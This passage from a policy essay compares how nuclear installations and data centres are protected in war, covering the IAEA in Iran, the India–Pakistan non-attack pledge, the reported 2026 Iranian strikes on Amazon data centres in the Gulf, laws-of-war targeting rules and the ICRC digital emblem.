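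Grossi denied this in October 2025, saying that AI helps the agency filter information while human inspectors draw the conclusions, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025). That account is an AI-written summary, so its wording of his remarks may not be exact. Still, the June finding has a well-documented history that doesn't depend on any software. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) explains that the board asked for the assessment in November 2024, after years of unanswered questions. Some of those questions were about uranium particles that inspectors had physically collected.

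An accused government will probably make the same complaint about any AI inspector. The IAEA could answer that people had reached the verdict. The sponsors of an AI inspector would have to defend a machine's judgement without being able to publish the secret files it was based on.

### A pledge without inspectors

India and Pakistan chose a much simpler arrangement. In December 1988 they signed an agreement not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations, or to help anyone else do so. It took effect in January 1991. On 1 January each year, the two governments exchange lists of the installations the agreement covers, with their latitude and longitude. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, and the lists are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they are complete.

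The agreement covers reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. It protects civilian and military sites equally, including plants that make material for bombs, so the two states didn't need anyone to determine which sites were civilian.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, which are rumoured to contain a nuclear weapons store. A senior Indian air force officer denied reports that India had also hit the hills, and the IAEA said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation. Neither side is confirmed to have attacked a nuclear installation. On 1 January 2026 the two countries exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th year in a row, according to India's foreign ministry.

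The pledge therefore held through a serious test, but that does not prove that it restrained anyone. India may not have wanted to bomb a reactor in a four-day conflict even without the pledge.

### Four explanations and three cases

India and Pakistan might spare each other's nuclear sites for at least four reasons. Each could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. The wind could carry fallout from a burning reactor back over the border. Each has nuclear plants that the other could attack in return, and both have pledged not to attack such sites. All four reasons favour restraint, so we can't tell from the sites' survival which of them mattered.

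| | Iraq, 1981 | Iran, 2025 | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspection | Yes | Yes, with gaps since 2021 | None under the pledge |
| Threat of nuclear retaliation | No | No | Yes |
| Danger of fallout | Low, because the reactor had not started | Lower at the plants attacked than at a working power reactor | High at working reactors |
| Similar sites at risk on both sides | Not equally | Not equally | Yes |
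| Mutual pledge | No | No | Yes |
| Attacked | Yes | Yes | No confirmed attack |

Iraq and Iran provide little evidence about what protected India's and Pakistan's nuclear sites, because nearly everything that might have done so was weak or missing in Iraq and Iran. Separating the explanations would require cases where only some of them apply, such as two hostile nuclear powers without a pledge, or a pledge between states that couldn't retaliate. States inspect and attack sites for some of the same reasons, mainly suspicion, so the table is not evidence that inspection invites attack. Inspectors worked at more than 1,400 facilities worldwide in 2025, and very few of those have ever been bombed. Israel also bombed an alleged reactor in Syria in 2007 that was not under inspection.

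The Iranian sites allow a slightly better comparison, because the attackers and the war were the same. The attackers hit the unfuelled reactor at Khondab and apparently left the fuelled ones at Tehran and Bushehr alone, as one would expect if they feared fallout. But they may also have hit Khondab because it worried them more as a future source of plutonium. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but this conventional retaliation did not protect it. A threat of nuclear retaliation might have protected Iran or Iraq, but neither could make one.

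Bombing a data centre releases no radioactive cloud, so fear of fallout would not protect one. The threat of retaliation could deter an open attack between the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons. It would be less likely to deter covert sabotage, which the victim might mistake for an ordinary fault. Reciprocity should hold while both countries depend about equally on their data centres, but would weaken if one fell so far behind that it had less to lose.

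Two governments could easily copy the India–Pakistan pledge by exchanging the coordinates of their data centres every January. A pledge that covered every data centre, as the original covers every kind of nuclear plant, would need no inspectors, but it would also protect the projects that Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to stop. A pledge that protected only civilian data centres would avoid that, but someone would have to check which ones were civilian, and check again whenever their work changed.

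## The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, calls this perhaps the first attack on commercial data centres by a party to an armed conflict. Banking and food-delivery apps depended on the two sites, so the sites look like the civilian compute that inspections are supposed to protect. Proof of civilian use might have prevented the strikes, depending on why Iran attacked.

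### What Iran hit

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing power and storage. It divides each region into *availability zones* of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails.

Amazon first said only that "objects" had struck a site in the UAE and started a fire. On 3 March, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, it said that drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

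Press reports differ on where the strikes hit. 404 Media reported missile strikes on Dubai, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* put the Emirati sites in Abu Dhabi. Amazon's statement named only the countries, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. It is also unclear whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data centre or had a different target.

Two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain failed, according to the lawyer Mahmoud Abuwasel (2026) in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*. About 60 Amazon services went down or ran badly, and people in the UAE couldn't use many of their apps. The outages also disrupted some banking operations, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

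| Date (2026) | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 March | Drones hit two facilities directly | A nearby strike damaged one facility |
| April | Repairs continued | Disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline |
| 21 July | No new strike on Amazon reported | Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's site with cruise missiles |
| 15 September | Amazon gave up on data held only in one zone and was still working on the other two | Amazon gave up on all data held only in the region |

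Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. Most customers there had moved their work elsewhere before April, but those who kept the only copy of their data in the region lost it permanently. Amazon said it would give an update on Bahrain in early 2027 and gave no date for a full recovery in the UAE.

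The July strike is much less certain than the ones in March. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reports that nobody had independently confirmed the strike and that Amazon had not immediately commented. If it happened, it hit a region that had already been offline for about three months.

Iranian media also claimed that the March attacks had targeted Microsoft. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reports this claim, citing the *Financial Times*, but notes that only Amazon had reported damage.

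### Iran's reasons and the evidence for them

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Iranian state television said the purpose of the attack was "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's operations. Iran also pointed to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Amazon and Google provide cloud services to Israel's government and military.

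Amazon is one of four companies contracted to supply cloud computing to the Pentagon. It is also a major host of Anthropic's Claude models, which American forces reportedly used in the campaign against Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) concludes that the cloud serving the Gulf's banks was also processing targeting data.

No public report shows that Amazon's data centres in the Gulf did this work, and the company has data centres in many other countries. Just Security notes that American rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Running an AI model close to the fighting is a more plausible use of the Gulf sites than storage, because it would save time, but nobody has shown that this happened either. Whether other countries'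 armed forces used the sites is also unknown.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The laws of war divide objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and *military objectives*. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but lawyers generally regard the definition as binding on every state.

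The first test of whether a data centre is a military target concerns the work done inside it, so a contract between its owner and an army isn't enough. A data centre that analyses intelligence for an army meets this test, but one that only stores personnel records for park rangers does not, even if the rangers work for the defence ministry. Just Security explains that a data centre doesn't remain a target just because it once trained a model that an army now runs elsewhere.

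By these tests, being dangerous would not be enough to make an AI project a lawful target in wartime. The project would have to contribute to military action or be planned to do so. A peacetime attack of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues discuss would also have to satisfy the separate rules on when a state may use force.

An attacker that isn't sure what a building does must presume that it is civilian. According to Just Security, how certain the attacker needs to be depends partly on how valuable the target would be and how many civilians would suffer from a mistake. But the attacker must reach that certainty before the attack, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data centre to find out what was in it.

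### One building, an army and a bank

Suppose an army rents 50 of the 1,000 server racks in a data centre, and a bank and a hospital use the other 950. If the army's work passes both tests, most lawyers would say the whole building is a military objective. The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz explained this view to The Intercept (2026) and added that an army's choice to share a building with civilian services might itself raise legal concerns.

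The attacker must still respect *proportionality*, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. States disagree about which harm counts. In the view of the United States and Israel, damage to the other 950 racks doesn't count because they are part of a military objective, so the attacker has to consider only harm to the people inside and to whatever is nearby.

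The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count damage to the civilian racks as civilian harm. It would also expect the attacker to look for a less harmful method, such as a cyberattack that cut off the army's access without disrupting a bank that used the same data centre.

On both views, the attacker must count the deaths it can foresee if the hospital loses its records. It doesn't have to count mere inconvenience, so it could leave out people in Dubai who couldn't reach their bank accounts, unless they came to physical harm, for example by going hungry. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object", so the attacker might not have to count the permanent loss of customers' files, which may be the most lasting civilian damage from the Gulf strikes.

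If the army keeps copies of its data in five places, destroying one gives the attacker little military advantage, so less civilian harm would be enough to make the attack excessive.

### Were the strikes lawful?

Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes the strikes as likely war crimes, but then says there is too little information to decide and concludes only that there is a risk they were indiscriminate and unlawful. SMEX, a digital-rights group in the region, thinks data centres should not be lawful targets, but wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets.

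In November the Iranian news agency Mehr argued that computing that serves both the economy and military aims no longer has civilian immunity. A case from the Spanish–American War of 1898 gives this some support. American forces attacked the lines of a British-owned telegraph company in Cuba, saying that the company was carrying military messages. The company later sued, and a tribunal found the attack justified. But Mehr's argument holds only if the particular site did military work, and Iran has not publicly shown that the Amazon sites did.

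ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that a commercial data centre can become a military objective, but notes that the public record doesn't establish that these strikes were lawful. Just Security also gives no final judgment. Based on what is publicly known, the presumption of civilian use seems to me to favour Amazon, but Iran may have had intelligence it hasn't published.

Iranian media presented the July strike as retaliation for an American attack on the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). The 1977 treaty forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation could not justify the strike unless its target was already a military objective.

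### Would a clean verdict have stopped Iran?

A state might attack a data centre to stop a dangerous AI project, to disable an enemy's military computing, or to punish the enemy and its partners. The 2025 proposal to spare consumer services was based on the first motive, and there is no sign of that motive in these strikes. Iran's reported statements don't accuse Amazon of building a destabilising AI, so a finding that the sites contained no such project would have made no difference.

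If Iran wanted to disable military computing, an inspection finding that the sites did no military work might have mattered a great deal. But Iran struck one day after the war began, so a recent finding would have had to be available already. The inspection would also have needed the consent of the UAE, Amazon and probably the United States, since American forces were the suspected customer. And Iran would have had to believe the finding even though the United States, Amazon's home country, had just attacked it during negotiations.

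Proof of civilian use does not deter an attacker that wants to cause economic harm. It might even help the attacker choose a target, for example if a certificate showed that a building ran half a country's banks. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), an article from CNN, describes Iran's strategy of answering military strength with economic harm, which also included firing at refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions.

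Motives can also mix, as RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* stresses. An example with invented numbers shows how this limits a verdict. Let *q* be the probability that a site does military work, *M* the gain from destroying that work, *E* the gain from the economic damage, and *C* the price the attacker expects to pay in retaliation and condemnation. The attack is worthwhile if

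*qM* + *E* > *C*.

Suppose *M* = 10, *C* = 6 and *q* = 0.5. If *E* = 2, the gain is 7, which exceeds *C*, so the state attacks. A clean verdict that lowers *q* to 0.05 reduces the gain to 2.5, and the state does not attack. If *E* = 7, the gain after the same verdict is 7.5, so the state attacks anyway. With these numbers, a clean verdict can prevent an attack only if *E* is between 1 and 5.5.

A verdict could also raise *C*, because the attacker could no longer plausibly call the strike a mistake. If the outcry over hitting a certified civilian site raised *C* to 8, even the attacker with *E* = 7 would have reason to stop. This may be the more useful effect against a state that cares about its reputation. But Iran openly claimed responsibility for the March strikes and has since threatened more, which suggests condemnation didn't worry it much.

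Nobody outside the Iranian leadership can say what *E* was, but later threats suggest that it was high. In October the Iranian security official Mohsen Rezaei warned that American data centres and cables in the region could be destroyed if the war resumed, according to Báo Mới's *Hạ tầng số hơn 2.000 tỷ USD của Mỹ*. He valued American interests in the region at over $2 trillion and said that Iran had not yet chosen specific targets.

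Iran also seems to choose targets by company rather than by building. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in late March the IRGC published a list of 18 companies as possible targets. (Responsible Statecraft mentions a list of 29 technology targets.) In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to any AI or data company "aiding invasions". A company that helps the American military in Virginia would fall under that threat in Bahrain too, even if its servers there did no military work. The legal test applies to each building, so an inspector who followed it would be checking something Iran may not have cared about.

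Gulf governments and companies have mostly turned to physical protection instead. The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country and may put some of it underground. Owners can also buy drone jammers, nets or missile defences, though these reduce profits. Hendrycks and colleagues want states not to fortify data centres, but owners in the Gulf now have a commercial reason to do so.

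Backups in other countries might do more than any of this, because they reduce *E*. A customer with a backup in Europe lost some time but no data when data centre services in Bahrain went offline. But some governments forbid companies to move data abroad, and a backup doesn't replace the building or its chips.

### Keeping military work out of civilian buildings

States already have a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. For data centres, Just Security suggests three ways to do this:

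- An army can build its own data centres. South Korea did, so when North Korea attacked its military data centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.
- An army that rents from a company can have its work done in separate facilities. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres for the Pentagon.
- If an army has to share, it can at least avoid the buildings that serve hospitals and banks.

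Lawfare gives companies similar advice, and also recommends that they tell others about the civilian nature of their operations.

Military and civilian data have to be physically separated. Software can keep an army's files apart from a bank's, but if both are in one building, most lawyers would still treat the whole building as a target. Even separate buildings may be too close together. A nearby strike seriously damaged Amazon's facility in Bahrain without hitting it, so a military data centre across the car park would put a civilian one at risk.

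Military and civilian work also has to stay separate in an emergency. When a data centre fails, its operator moves customers' work to other data centres. If some of that work is military, a civilian building may become a military objective within minutes. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* warns that militaries' work may already be spread across neutral countries in this way, and that an enemy might feel compelled to attack it there. An army would need its own spare capacity to keep its work separate.

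Armies have reasons to resist this separation. Israel has argued that large technology companies offer it advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centres can't match. Separation also makes military sites easier to identify, as in the earlier example of the ten sites, and lets an enemy attack them without the risk of disrupting a bank.

### Proving the separation

According to the commentary site Stratheia, no mechanism exists that could establish whether a commercial data centre is doing military work at a given moment. Attestation could provide part of one by producing a signed record of the code being run, but an army and a bank can run the same code. A language model that summarises customers' complaints can also summarise intercepted messages, and the record would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, an AI inspector would have to examine what the model was doing and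 for whom, which would mean reading the private data of the bank's customers.

Random checks like Cankaya's would work badly here too, because a small amount of military work can change a building's legal status. If an army uses one rack out of 1,000, an inspector that checks 300 at random has a 30% chance of including it, and would have to check 950 to reach 95%. The inspector could start with the operator's customer records, but the army might rent its rack through a contractor.

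A simpler measure would be for states to agree on a list of protected sites, like the one India and Pakistan exchange each year. Disclosing their locations would reveal little, since large data centres already appear on public maps. The law currently provides no such list. According to a July explainer from Just Security, civilian objects are whatever is not a military objective, and calling a building "critical" or "essential" adds no legal protection.

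In the Gulf, though, a list would lack the reciprocity that India and Pakistan have. Iran would be promising to spare valuable American and Emirati data centres, and in return it would probably want something other than safety for its own. Given how it explained the July strike, it might ask for a promise not to attack its nuclear plants. A list that covered both kinds of site would at least give each side something to lose by breaking the agreement.

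### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a way to mark protected computers, much as a red cross marks an ambulance. Hospitals and aid organisations depend on servers that an attacker can't recognise as theirs from outside. In 2022 hackers broke into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people whom the ICRC and its partners were trying to help.

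The *digital emblem* is a cryptographic signature that certifies that a system belongs to the Red Cross or Red Crescent, or to a civilian or military health service. DCOD's *Le CICR adopte l'emblème numérique ADEM contre les cyberattaques* (2026) explains that computers can publish it through the system that translates web addresses into network locations. An attacker's software can read and check the signature without contacting the protected computer, so checking doesn't reveal the attacker, and the attacker can't claim afterwards that it didn't know the computer was protected.

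A NATO cyber-defence centre tested the digital emblem prototype in Estonia in November 2025, in an exercise where military teams simulated attacks on marked targets. The ICRC and the Swiss university ETH Zurich presented the prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026. *Red Cross plans digital emblem to protect humanitarian services from cyberattacks* (Taştan Sevinç, 2026) reports that several national Red Cross societies have tested it, and that more tests and international technical standards will follow. According to DCOD, worldwide use would also require governments to update the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC was still seeking support for the project when it presented it at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, in November (ICRC, *The Digital Emblem*, 2026).

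The emblem would not have protected Amazon's data centres, because it doesn't cover banks or commercial clouds and warns hackers rather than drone operators. It also relies on honest users, because the signature shows who owns a system but not whether someone has started using it for military work.

An emblem could still help a hospital whose records are in a commercial data centre. Attackers can often say that they couldn't foresee the harm, because operators seldom reveal which services a building hosts. If the hospital's servers carried an emblem, and the attacker could tell which building they were in, it would be harder for the attacker to ignore patients when weighing the harm a strike would cause. But publishing the servers' location would also help an attacker that wanted to hurt the patients.
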